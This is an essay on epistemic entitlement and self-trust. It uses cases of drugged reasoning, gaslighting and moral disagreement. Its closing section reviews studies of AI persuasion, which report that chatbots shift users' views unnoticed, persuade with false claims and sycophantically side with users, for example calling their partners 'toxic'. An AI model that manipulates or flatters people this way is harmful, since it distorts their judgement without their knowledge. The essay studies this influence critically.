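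This does not mean that she should believe nothing. She could not stop believing that there is a floor under her feet, and if she did suspend judgement about everything, that would include her reason for doing so. Perhaps no response to such a drug is fully rational, as Christensen suspects about its most extreme forms. In that case, people can lose the entitlement and still have no better option than to keep relying on their reasoning.

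### Whether trust can be regained

On Michael Bergmann's distinction, any defence Anna could give of her faculties would be malignantly circular, because after taking XX she has reason to doubt all her sources of belief. Bergmann is more optimistic that trust in one's faculties can survive Plantinga's evolutionary argument. In *Commonsense Naturalism* (2002), he follows Reid in holding that people have a strong warrant for trusting their faculties, and that this warrant does not come from argument. It can remain even if the way their faculties came about makes them unlikely to be reliable. A person who clearly remembers walking alone in the woods may reasonably go on believing she was there, even if all the evidence suggests she was elsewhere committing a crime.

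The reply works less well in the drug case. The woman in the woods has evidence that she did something else that day, but no evidence that her memory has failed. If she learned that she had also taken XX, her vivid recollection would lose most of its value, because one would expect the drug to produce vivid false recollections.

In *Global Debunking Arguments* (2023), Moon agrees with Plantinga that total doubt of this kind is possible, and that a person who has it cannot reason her way out. She can lose it only in some other way, such as through an action that happens to help, by luck, or by the grace of God. Anna might go to bed and wake up with the drug out of her system, or a doctor might give her an antidote. The antidote would repair her faculties whether or not she had any reason to believe that it would, whereas the controller's answer helps Aisha by giving her a further premise.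 If the doctor merely told Anna that she was immune, she would have to wonder whether she had heard or understood correctly, or whether there was a doctor in the room.

However, Anna could lose her doubt without regaining the entitlement, for example by forgetting that she took XX. If the drug had ruined her faculties, she would then trust them as confidently as ever and be wrong about nearly everything. On Burge's theory, she would have no warrant for the beliefs they produced. If the drug had never affected her, forgetting that she took it might restore her warrant completely, even though she would feel the same in both cases.

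Information that Anna already has can prevent the doubt from arising. Plantinga calls this deflecting a defeater, as opposed to defeating it afterwards. If Anna took the antidote first and knows that it always works, learning about XX gives her no reason for alarm. Learning the same fact about the antidote helps her at breakfast but not at noon. The order probably matters only because she had no reason to suspect her faculties when she read the label at breakfast, whereas by noon XX may have ruined them. But even if she read the label at breakfast, at noon she has to rely on her memory of it, and a sceptic could ask why she trusts that memory.

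### Expecting to be drugged

People can also foresee that something will interfere with their judgement. In *Belief and the Will* (1984), Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person defers to her future self. Spohn (2023) states this reflection principle formally. In the usual notation, where P₀ stands for a person's present probabilities and P₁ for her later ones, it is

P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x.

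If Anna supposes that tomorrow morning she will be 70 per cent confident of rain, then on that supposition she should be 70 per cent confident of rain now. This is sensible if she expects to read the forecast before then, because her opinion will be better informed tomorrow than it is today.

Van Fraassen supported the principle with an argument about betting. If someone violates it, a bookmaker who knows no more than she does can offer her bets, some now and some later, that each seem fair to her but together are certain to lose her money. In *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), Christensen answered with the example of a drug called LSQ, which makes people confident that they can fly. If Anna thinks somebody has slipped LSQ into her drink, she may expect to be almost certain within the hour that she can fly, but she plainly should not be almost certain now that she will be able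 to. A bookmaker could also make a sure profit from a married couple who share their money and disagree about the weather, by betting with each separately, but nobody thinks this makes their disagreement irrational.

In *Distorted Reflection* (2009), R. A. Briggs replaces the principle with one that corrects for the distortion a person expects. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an investment is sound. Tonight she will meet the seller, and she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that he will drug her. If he does, she will learn nothing and will become 90 per cent confident that the investment is sound. If he doesn't, she will study the accounts properly, and there is one chance in five that they will justify 90 per cent confidence. Over 100 such evenings, he drugs her on 50, and she becomes confident on all of them, but the investment is sound on only 10. On the other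 50, she becomes confident on 10, and the investment is sound on 9 of those. So she becomes confident on 60 evenings and is right on 19 of them. If Anna supposes that she will be 90 per cent confident tonight, she should therefore be only about 32 per cent confident now.

Anna can make this correction because she is reasoning before the meeting. Afterwards she may find the investment so obviously sound that she no longer takes the possibility of a drug seriously. She would be wise to write down her reasons beforehand, or to ask her brother not to let her sign anything until the morning.

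### Gaslighting

Someone who wants to control another person can also give her evidence that she is unreliable. In the film *Gaslight* (1944), a man hides his wife Paula's brooch and takes pictures down from the wall, and each time he persuades her that she did it and forgot. When he searches the attic at night for hidden jewels, he turns on the gas there, which dims the lamps in the rest of the house. Paula notices, and he lets her think she is imagining it. Her memory and eyesight are fine, but she comes to believe that she is losing her mind.

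Kate Abramson gave the standard philosophical account in *Turning Up the Lights on Gaslighting* (2014). The gaslighter, who may not be fully aware of what he is doing, tries to make someone feel that her perceptions, memories and reactions are so groundless as to be crazy, not just mistaken. He wants her to agree with him about the brooch, but also to stop being someone whose disagreement could count. Abramson thinks he does this mainly through manipulation, such as exploiting her love for him, rather than by giving her reasons. In *Epistemic Dimensions of Gaslighting* (2019), Andrew Spear replies that this neglects the victim's point of view. Paula has good grounds for trusting her husband, who seems to share her evidence and appears to disagree sincerely, so she may be reasoning sensibly when she begins to doubt herself.

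Some invented figures show how sensible reasoning could mislead Paula. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that her memory is failing, and that the chance of something going missing on any given day is 40 per cent if it is failing and 2 per cent if it is not. If things go missing three days running, she should be about 99 per cent confident that her memory is failing. But this assumes that nobody is moving them. Suppose she also thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that her husband is moving things, and that they would go missing just as often if he were. After the same three days, her confidence that her memory is failing should be just under 50 per cent. Further incidents could never raise it above 50 per cent, because losses like that of the brooch are equally likely on either explanation. She needs a different kind of evidence, and in the film she gets it when a detective visits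 the house and also sees the lamps grow dim.

Paula can still answer her husband under Christensen's demand for independence. If her memory is in question, she cannot reply that she remembers putting the brooch in her bag, but she can use anything else she knows, such as that the lamps dim only on evenings when he is out. She can also apply the demand to her trust in him. Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, points out that setting disputed beliefs aside also leaves a person with less evidence that those who disagree with her are likely to be right. Paula's confidence in her husband depends on what she remembers of his past honesty, so the worse she takes her memory to be, the less reason it gives her to accept his word that it is failing.

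This kind of resistance is hard to practise, and it does not always preserve a victim's entitlement. If the staged evidence is good enough and she has no reason to suspect a trick, any theory that lets misleading evidence defeat warrant implies that the deception has removed her warrant for beliefs that were true and well founded. Lasonen-Aarnio can say that those beliefs remain rational, but she would also have to call Paula unreasonable for keeping them, which seems wrong when Paula is refusing to believe her husband's lies.

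A pilot who trusts herself too long may crash, but the standard for losing the entitlement should still not be so low that any confident accusation meets it. If it were, people could lose the right to rely on their own memory whenever someone found it convenient to call them confused. They would also become more dependent on their accuser, since they would have nobody else's judgement to use in place of their own. Aisha can safely give way quickly because her doubt covers one calculation, it will pass when she descends, and the controller who checks her figures gains nothing by misleading her. Giving way is riskier for Paula because her doubt covers most of her life and the man who offers to remember things for her is the one who hid the brooch.

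## Whether the entitlement covers moral reflection

Paula's doubts ended when a detective saw the lamps grow dim. If her husband had instead persuaded her that a good wife never questions her husband, no detective could have checked that belief by visiting the house. She would have had to reflect on what married people owe each other, using the moral sense that he had been trying to change.

Moral reflection means forming and revising moral views by weighing intuitions, principles and arguments. Jeff McMahan's *Moral Intuition* (2013) gives the example of someone who is unsure about abortion. She starts from a belief she is surer of, that killing an adult human being is much worse than killing a mouse, and asks why. Killing a dog also seems worse than killing a mouse, apparently because the dog loses more by dying. But killing a genius does not seem worse than killing a dullard, so the size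 of the loss cannot be the whole explanation. Once she better understands what makes killing wrong, she can ask how much of that applies to a fetus. She adjusts her principles and intuitions until they fit together, a state John Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

McMahan objects to philosophers who begin with a moral theory and ignore intuitions. He argues that there is no agreement on what would show a moral theory to be correct, and that even philosophers who deny intuitions any authority often argue from them. If he is right, moral intuition seems to be a basic source of belief in Alston's sense, since any convincing argument for its reliability would have to use it.

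### What each theory implies

Suppose Anna's grandmother, before she died, made Anna promise never to sell her piano. Nobody plays it, selling it would harm nobody, and Anna could use the money. Selling it still seems wrong to her.

When Anna consults this intuition, she presupposes that her moral intuitions have some connection with what is right. She could ask whether they have guided her well in the past, but she would need moral judgement to decide which of her past choices were good. Wright's conditions therefore seem to hold, as long as she has no sufficient reason to think that her intuitions are unreliable. However, his treatment of modal intuition suggests that while she may be entitled to trust the faculty, she is not entitled to any particular view of what moral facts are, such as that they hold whatever anyone thinks or that they depend on a society's customs.

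It is hard to separate the question of Anna's entitlement from the question of what moral facts are like. If right and wrong depend on each society's customs, Anna and a foreigner can disagree without either being mistaken, but if moral facts are the same for everyone, at least one of them is wrong. Anna therefore needs some view of moral facts before she can tell whether disagreement is a reason to doubt her intuitions, and her entitlement depends on whether she has such a reason.

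Wright's conditions also seem to protect some terrible moral outlooks. A slave-owner who found it obvious that some people exist to serve others could test this belief only by making further moral judgements. Wright could reply that the slave-owner had sufficient reason for doubt, because the people he enslaved plainly disagreed. But this reply works only if other people's moral intuitions give one reason to doubt one's own.

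Enoch and Schechter defend relying on moral intuition by appealing to deliberation, one of the projects they think reason requires. Enoch makes a more ambitious argument in *Taking Morality Seriously*, as Mikayla Kelley explains in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*. He argues that deliberating commits people to believing there are facts about what they ought to do that don't depend on anyone's psychology and that nobody could restate in purely descriptive terms. Without that belief, he argues, they would lose much of their reason to deliberate, so they are justified in holding it.

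This gives Anna some reason to think there is a right answer about the piano, but it does not identify that answer. Kelley doubts the argument justifies any particular intuition. Someone who stopped believing that a friend's pain is a reason to help would still have plenty of reason to keep deliberating about other things. At most, deliberation requires people to rely on some of their intuitions some of the time.

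Kelley also tries to answer McPherson and Plunkett's complaint that usefulness for deliberation has the wrong kind of connection with truth. Her example is a person who wants to find out where she can buy lion's mane mushrooms near her home. The person has to decide whether to try the farmers' market, how to get there, and what to do when an accident blocks the road. Deliberation is thus part of how people find things out, and Kelley concludes that what deliberation presupposes can have epistemic justification. But a completely selfish person could find the mushrooms just as easily. The search requires her to believe that some ways of reaching her goal are better than others, but it is less clear that it requires any belief about what she owes other people.

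On Burge's theory, however carefully Anna reflects, she has an entitlement only if there is a reliable moral competence behind her intuition. It is controversial whether people or their ancestors have ever dealt with wrongness as they have with round things. Ralph Wedgwood (2006) argues in *How we know what ought to be* that intuitions about what one ought to do are by their nature weakly connected with truth, which makes it rational to rely on them even though they are fallible. A weak connection may not be enough for Burge, as his rabbit example showed.

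### How moral intuition differs from sight

People looking at the same apple nearly always agree about its colour, but they disagree more about morality. Ignorance of the facts or bad reasoning is often the cause, though Wedgwood thinks that some moral disagreement has neither cause. "The Moral Evil Demons", his chapter in Feldman and Warfield's *Disagreement* (2010), gives the example of eating meat for pleasure. One person finds it obvious that nobody may kill a creature that can suffer just to enjoy eating it. Another finds it obvious that only creatures that can think rationally, or have the potential to, have such strong protection. Both may have their facts right and reason well. If moral truth is the same for everyone, at least one of them has misleading intuitions, and if those intuitions fit together well, further reflection will not reveal the mistake.

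Wedgwood calls whatever causes such an undetectable error a moral evil demon. It might be a person's upbringing, culture or character. Moral evil demons probably exist, whereas Descartes's demon is a philosopher's invention and real hallucinations usually contain some incoherence that people can detect. Wedgwood adds that disagreement in theology, philosophy and history can be as deep as in ethics, so ethics is unusual only by comparison with something like perception.

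Suppose that 60 per cent of people think eating meat is permissible and 40 per cent think it is wrong. Then a person chosen at random has at most a 60 per cent chance of being right, whatever the correct answer is. This resembles the statistic about people who misdate their holidays, except that nobody can look up the right answer to find out who is reliable. The calculation gives much less reason for doubt where people agree. Vavova points out that people rarely disagree about the most basic moral beliefs, such as that pain is bad and that people should take care of their children.

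Moral inquiry also lacks an agreed test of success. Physics contradicts many things that seem obvious, and people accept this because its theories predict events and give them control over nature. McMahan sees nothing comparable in ethics. As a result, moral intuition lacks the kind of support that a successful prediction would provide, but no moral theory has enough authority to make Anna give up an intuition she finds compelling.

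People also know a good deal about what shapes their moral intuitions. McMahan mentions religious teaching, social prejudice, self-interest and even long commitment to a moral theory. Peter Singer, whom McMahan quotes, proposed assuming that all particular moral intuitions probably come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, or customs that once helped a group survive, and thought it best to forget about them. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, which the philosopher Andreas Mogensen examines in his thesis *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, natural selection would have favoured moral intuitions that helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those intuitions were true.

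Knowing that an intuition has a cause is not enough to discredit it, since a good upbringing is also a cause. Wedgwood uses this point to resist a general scepticism. In a prison whose guards routinely remove sleeping inmates' brains and put them in vats, a prisoner should doubt his senses, because he could very easily be one of the victims. But if Anna had a good upbringing, she could have had a bad one only if her whole life had gone differently, so her moral beliefs may be quite secure even if many other people's are not. This would reassure Anna if she could tell which kind of upbringing she had, but the slave-owner could reason the same way and be just as confident that his own was good.

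### Whether self-trust extends to other people

Anna tells her brother about the piano. It strikes him that there is nothing wrong with selling it, since nobody will ever be worse off. He knows everything she knows about the promise, and neither of them can find a mistake in the other's thinking. If she may trust her intuition without evidence of its reliability, must she trust his too?

Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), and Foley both argue that trusting oneself commits a person to some trust in others. Anna learned most of her concepts and many of her beliefs from other people, so she cannot trust her own mind while dismissing theirs as worthless. Their minds also work much like hers, and many of them developed in similar surroundings. Foley holds that her self-trust extends to people who resemble her.

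This kind of trust is weakest where Anna most needs guidance. If she trusts her brother because his mind resembles hers, their opposite intuitions about the piano are evidence that their minds differ in this respect. Foley accepts that disagreement can stop trust from extending to another person. His argument therefore gives Anna a reason to take her brother's word on many subjects, but it often lets her keep her own opinion when they disagree.

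Wedgwood thinks that even this argument claims too much. Children may have to believe nearly everything they hear to learn a language, but it does not follow that adults should keep doing so. He also argues that Anna's intuition can lead her directly to a belief about the piano, without her having to think about her own mind, while her brother's intuition can affect her only through her belief that he has it. He concludes that she can rationally have a fundamental trust in her own intuitions that she could not have in his, even if she wanted to.

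He is not recommending that she think, "I'm me, so I'm probably right." She is thinking about the promise, and concludes that selling the piano would probably be wrong and that her brother, who believes otherwise, is therefore probably mistaken. She treats his opinion as evidence, like the colour of litmus paper. How much it should move her depends on what she already had reason to believe about his judgement. If they had disagreed about such things before and she had always come round to his view, she should give his intuition more weight than her own. In other cases she should become less confident without giving up her belief.

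### Mogensen's case for equal trust

*Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters*, also by Mogensen, contains a detailed argument against this asymmetry. The argument connects three principles:

1. Default Self-Trust: if a person has a moral intuition, she has prima facie justification for believing what it tells her.
2. Parity of Trust: if she knows that someone else has a moral intuition, she has prima facie justification for believing what it tells him, and it is as strong as if the intuition were her own, other things being equal.
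3. The Concessive Principle: if she believes something because of a moral intuition, and knows that someone else believes the contrary because of a contrary intuition, this is a defeater for her belief.

The Concessive Principle follows from Parity of Trust. Anna's intuition gives her some justification for believing that it would be wrong to sell the piano. By Parity, her brother's intuition gives her equally strong justification for believing that it would not be. Because the two conflict, his intuition defeats the support that hers provides. She might still keep her belief if she had a separate argument for it, or if she knew that he was drunk or wanted a share of the money. But they have looked for such differences and found none. Mogensen calls this a brute conflict and thinks that both should suspend judgement.

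Invented figures show how much depends on Parity. Suppose that, before anyone's intuitions are considered, selling the piano is as likely to be wrong as not. Suppose also that Anna's intuitions about such things are right 80 per cent of the time, and that different people's errors are independent. Going by her own intuition alone, she should be 80 per cent confident that selling it would be wrong. If she gives her brother's opposing intuition equal weight, her confidence falls to 50 per cent. If she has reason to think that he is right only 60 per cent of the time, it falls to about 73 per cent, which would be an example of the reduced but continuing confidence that Wedgwood allows. If she and her brother are equally reliable, but an equally reliable cousin shares her intuition, her confidence returns to 80 per cent.

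The cousin's effect makes a moral question depend partly on how many people Anna asks, which may seem strange, but parity does not settle moral questions by majority vote. If fifty people took their view of promises from the same priest, their errors would not be independent, and their agreement might provide little more evidence than one person's opinion.

Mogensen cannot get Parity from Default Self-Trust alone, because someone could say that having an intuition is different from knowing about one. Wedgwood takes this position, and it fits the liberal view that an experience justifies a belief by itself. It fits Wright's view less well. If Anna's intuition counts only because she has a prior entitlement to regard her intuitions as reliable, it is harder to explain why that entitlement should cover her intuitions and not her brother's.

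Mogensen argues against Wedgwood's position using a case of disagreement within one person. He imagines reading about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a side track. The side track loops back towards the five, but hitting a person standing on it would stop the trolley. At first, turning the trolley strikes him as permissible. After a cigarette break, he rereads the case just as carefully, and turning the trolley now strikes him as wrong. Mogensen thinks he should suspend judgement. Wedgwood's view, however, seems to let him side with whichever intuition he has now, unless he has evidence that his earlier one was reliable.

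Mogensen therefore revises Default Self-Trust to give equal weight to a person's past, present and future intuitions, other things being equal. If Anna should trust an intuition she can only remember, the difference between having an intuition and knowing about one cannot be what matters. The remaining difference between her past intuition and her brother's present one is that the first is hers.

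Mogensen uses a thought experiment to argue that whether an intuition is one's own does not matter either. Surgeons will divide a dying man's brain and put at least one half into a new body. The person who wakes up will seem to remember the man's life and will have the intuition that turning the trolley is permissible. On one common theory, this person is the same man only if nobody else continues his mental life. If only a person's own intuitions deserved default trust, a second successful transplant would take away the dying man's reason to believe that turning the trolley is permissible, which Mogensen finds bizarre.

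Believing what another person says creates a slight psychological connection with that person. If such connection, rather than identity, justified the asymmetry, a man who foolishly believed everything a stranger told him about ethics would gain more and more reason to trust her just by being gullible. Mogensen concludes that no special relation to oneself can justify the asymmetry.

The transplant cases do not bear on Wedgwood's main claim, which is about present intuitions, not identity. The objection therefore depends mainly on the cigarette break, and Wedgwood has a possible answer to that case. A person usually knows that a short break neither ruins nor greatly improves his moral judgement. If he trusts his present intuition, this knowledge gives him a reason to think his earlier one was about as good. Mogensen denies that the verdict depends on such background information, but it is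 hard to imagine the case without it. Anna has less information of this kind about her brother's mind, and much less about a stranger's.

The two sides also differ over what Anna should do if she knows very little about the person who disagrees with her. Kieran Setiya describes a stranger who agrees with other people about everything except ethics. He believes, for example, that everyone should be utterly selfish. Vavova thinks that disagreement with an equally reliable person calls for suspending judgement, but she denies that disagreement with this stranger does. As in Paula's case, setting the disputed beliefs aside removes Anna's reasons for thinking him reliable as well as her reasons for thinking him unreliable, so she has no good reason to treat him as an equal. Vavova accepts that people may have to suspend judgement about harder questions, such as whether the death penalty is ever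 justified, but she thinks their evidence about these is often poor or their judgement biased anyway.

On Mogensen's view, Anna should take the stranger's intuitions seriously unless she has a reason not to. She may well have one, since nearly everyone else's intuitions conflict with his. But if she met him before she met anyone else, his intuition would count for as much as hers, and many readers will find that hard to accept.

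### Standing firm and holding views tentatively

Robert Pasnau would let Anna keep her belief even if Mogensen were right about her evidence. He holds that trusting oneself is valuable in itself, not just as a way of finding the truth. If she suspended judgement because of her brother, she would be giving weight to a view whose merits she cannot see, and her beliefs would no longer match how things look to her. Pasnau thinks she may refuse to suspend judgement but does not have to refuse. He thinks self-trust matters most when a question is central to who a person is, and that it would be silly to stand firm about something like the amount of sugar in a recipe.

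His proposal explains why people admire those who stand by unpopular convictions, but it gives Anna no reason to think that her conviction is true. Critics make the same objection to Wright's entitlements and to Pascal's wager. The proposal also gives the most protection to the beliefs people have most at stake in, which self-interest and upbringing are most likely to distort. The slave-owner's moral views, for example, were no doubt central to who he was. And a person who is mistaken about ethics may harm others, who gain nothing from his self-trust.

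C. Thi Nguyen (2011), in *An Ethics of Uncertainty*, defends a more cautious kind of trust. He points out that people make most moral judgements quickly and without proof, and could hardly live without relying on them, so it is reasonable for Anna to trust her judgement, provided that she lets disagreement reduce her confidence. Nguyen rejects the common view that she need only listen to her brother's reasons, think again, and then believe whatever seems right. Thinking again uses the same abilities that the disagreement has called into question, so it would be like Aisha repeating her fuel calculation in thin air.

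Nguyen argues that Anna would be using her brother to check her own thinking, as scientists check one another's results, and that this takes more moral effort than ignoring him. This is his answer to the common worry that adjusting one's moral views to other people's is a kind of obedience, like a soldier doing whatever he is told. He adds that self-doubt should lead to restraint in action. Anna can easily follow this advice by keeping the piano while she is unsure, because she can sell it later but may never be able to buy it back. The advice is harder to follow when waiting also does harm, for instance if she is deciding whether to report a colleague who may be hurting someone.

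### Intuitions, revision and reflection as a whole

Anna could be entitled to trust her intuition about the piano, her ability to revise such intuitions, or the whole process by which her moral views develop. Her claim to trust the particular intuition is the weakest, because Enoch and Schechter's argument does not apply to it specifically and her brother's disagreement gives her a specific reason to doubt it. An intuition that nearly everyone shares, such as that torturing a child for fun is wrong, is much more secure.

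Anna can doubt the intuition while trusting her ability to revise it. That ability includes noticing that two of her judgements conflict, seeing that a difference between two cases does not matter, and recognising that she believes something only because it suits her. Wedgwood thinks it is rational both to rely on intuitions and to correct them in this way. People sometimes give up moral views they grew up with, which they could not do if their intuitions simply determined what they believed. But revision also requires moral judgement, because to dismiss a feeling as prejudice, Anna has to judge that what prompted it is morally irrelevant. And if her intuitions were all wrong in a consistent way, she could make them fit together very well without getting any closer to the truth.

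The whole process includes Anna's own thinking, conversations with her brother, the books she reads, and what she learns by acting on her views and living with the results. Trusting it means expecting that her moral views will tend to improve if she keeps going, even if many of her present ones are wrong. Wright's and Enoch's arguments support this trust better than they support any single conclusion, because she cannot deliberate seriously about what to do while thinking that no amount of reflection could bring her nearer to the answer. She can trust the process and still have a great deal of doubt about the piano. Doubt about the process itself would be much harder to cope with, since she would have to use her moral judgement to decide which parts of the process had gone wrong.

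## Moral reflection when AI influence is suspected

Suppose Anna promised her late grandmother that she would keep her piano, and now spends several evenings discussing with an AI chatbot whether to sell it. At first, selling it seems wrong to her. By the end of the week, she thinks that a promise to someone who has died stops binding once keeping it benefits nobody, and she has found a buyer. Then she reads that AI systems can change people's moral and political views without their noticing. Her new view seems right to her, but she begins to wonder whether the chatbot helped her see something or manipulated her.

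How seriously she should take this worry depends partly on how much such systems influence people, which researchers have measured in experiments with tens of thousands of participants.

### Persuasion in conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them. Opinions ended up 8.3 points closer to the model's side than in a control group when the model was told simply to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.6 points closer when it was told to rely on facts and evidence. Telling the model to appeal to the participant's own moral values worked less well than the simple instruction.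 A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

These results alone do not show that AI is a special danger, because people can change each other's minds too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, had paid time to research them and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further. The AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation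 without these limits and about 12 with them, and the number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation would be.

Accuracy mattered much less. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel their partner had made things up. When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation therefore seems to leave only a small lasting change, but these results do not show what happens to someone who talks with a chatbot every evening.

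### Advice about everyday moral choices

Anna's question is closer to those in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026). In one of the paper's dilemmas, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. In the first study, 189 people read six such dilemmas with advice written by a language model. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read unselfish advice. Participants considered a philosopher more trustworthy than ChatGPT, but the advice influenced them equally whichever they thought had written it.

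In the second study, 490 people first asked a chatbot about problems someone might face. Half got useful answers, and the other half got absurd ones, such as advice to deal with lazy teammates by holding daily interpretive dance sessions. This second group rated their chatbot very poorly, but when it later gave sensible-looking advice about a dilemma, it influenced them as much as the good chatbot influenced the first group.

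The third study tested whether the chatbot's reasons affected how people responded to its advice. The chatbot advised 663 people to take the selfish option and gave good reasons, ridiculous reasons or none. Ridiculous reasons, such as the claim that a laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated if it sold for only $200, moved people about 7 points away from the selfish option. But good reasons were no more persuasive than a bare recommendation followed by a neutral description of the dilemma. Landes and colleagues conclude that people look for obvious faults in advice and defer to it if they find none.

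Some participants who received no reasons may have supplied their own instead of deferring to the advice. The good reason for selling online is the extra $100, which anyone who reads the dilemma can think of once somebody recommends selling that way. The study also measured opinions only minutes after the advice, so it does not show that the changes last. If participants did defer, they behaved much as Burge's Acceptance Principle permits, accepting what they read unless they had a reason not to, although it is doubtful whether the principle covers chatbots.

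### Influence that people do not notice

Anna knew she was discussing a moral question with a chatbot, but a writing assistant can influence people who think they are only getting help with their sentences. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that favoured one side, which affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

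*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* describes two further experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in which 2,582 people wrote about important public questions with a biased assistant. Their opinions also moved towards the assistant's side, and most of them noticed neither the bias nor its influence. According to the Particle.news article *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the questions included the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions, and the shift was roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Opinions shifted even when people did not accept the suggested text. Mor Naaman, who worked on both projects, told Scientific American that the team had warned people before and after the task, but "nothing helped".

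The suggestions may work by directing people's attention. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with such tools, suggests that writers adopt the assistant's framing of a question and then develop it in their own tone and from their own experience. A writer who later looks back will find her own memories and reasoning in the text, which makes it hard to see where the framing came from. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, but its explanation fits how few people noticed the influence.

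Chatbots can also influence people by taking their side, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those whose chatbot did not, and were somewhat less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and described it as objective just as often as the other group did. The size of the difference is hard to interpret because the researchers instructed the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified. A neutral adviser might have produced results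 in between.

### Moral verdicts in real conversations

People who take part in experiments do not choose what the chatbot argues for, so real use may be different. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's value judgements, for example because she handed her moral decisions over to the AI. Milder cases were more common, particularly in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. About 8 per cent of those had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions.

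In a typical case of distorted value judgements, users asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave them. Most users who received such verdicts had asked for them, and few objected. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than usual.

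Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user's value judgements had actually become distorted. They warn that this is weak evidence, because their method could detect a distortion only if the user recognised it in the same conversation. Some people did regret sending messages that Claude had drafted, typically with remarks such as "it wasn't me", but someone who hadn't noticed her values change would not feel that regret. They also define a distorted value judgement as one that does not fit the user's own values, so the mistaken judgements of a lifelong bigot who heard only agreement would not count as distorted.

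### Influence and manipulation

The experiments show that AI systems influence people's views, but good arguments do that too. Suppose the chatbot asked Anna why her grandmother had wanted the promise, and Anna remembered that her grandmother had hoped a great-grandchild would learn to play. If there are no great-grandchildren and never will be, Anna has learned something relevant about what she promised. The chatbot would have manipulated her if it had instead changed her view by exploiting a weakness in her reasoning, for example by praising her maturity whenever she leaned towards selling.

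Much of the persuasion in the experiments falls between these two cases. Participants heard many facts, and a true and relevant fact is a good reason. But if false claims persuade people as easily as true ones, those people are not responding only to good reasons. The advice in Landes and colleagues' study also moved people towards whichever option it recommended, so the same method could have moved them away from the right answer just as effectively as towards it. A court hears both sides before it decides because a skilled barrister can argue either, but Anna heard mostly one side.

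In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) distinguishes intentional manipulation from unintended influence. He discusses Claire, who grew up believing that white people are superior and later learns that science does not support this belief. A propagandist could use AI to send her racist messages so that she keeps the belief. But an AI system might also tell her that skin colour correlates with success in her society. This could encourage her to keep the belief, even though the correlation is not evidence of superiority and nobody was trying to mislead her.

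Whether Claire was misled deliberately or by accident makes little difference to whether her belief has warrant, since it is equally badly founded either way. The difference matters more when she tries to find out what went wrong, because someone who wants to mislead her can choose arguments that will pass her checks, while an accidental bias will not adapt to them.

### Whether Anna has sufficient reason for doubt

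One cautious response is that Anna loses her entitlement to every moral view she forms with the help of AI. The evidence gives this some support, because influence is common, people often fail to notice it, and warnings do not protect them. If Anna cannot tell which of her views a chatbot has distorted, it may seem safest to rely on none of them.

However, the rule would cover far too much. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI systems write all or part of about 9 per cent of US news articles, so even people who never use a chatbot form some views with AI help. The rule would also apply to Claire if a chatbot showed her that there was no evidence for her racist beliefs. She would lose her entitlement to the better view, though she would not be entitled to return to the old one.

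General evidence about AI influence, like a statistic about people who misdate their holidays, should usually lower Anna's confidence without removing it. Suppose one in ten of the views people form in conversations with AI comes from manipulation. Suppose also that manipulated views are right half the time and honestly formed ones 80 per cent of the time. If Anna knows only that her view came from such a conversation, she should be 77 per cent confident in it instead of 80. The reduction would be much larger if manipulation were more common, so this reply depends on how common manipulation is, which may change.

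A more moderate response is that her entitlement lapses only when she has a specific sign of manipulation. She might learn that the company behind the chatbot earns a commission on second-hand pianos, find that several of the facts the chatbot gave her were false, or notice that it discouraged her from talking to her brother. This response fits Wright's requirement of a sufficient reason for doubt, and it lets people keep what they have learned from honest conversations. Its weakness is that competent manipulation may leave no sign, so the more skilled the manipulator, the more likely the victim is to keep her entitlement. Participants in Landes and colleagues' study rejected advice that mentioned sentient laptops, but a manipulator is unlikely to give such an obvious sign.

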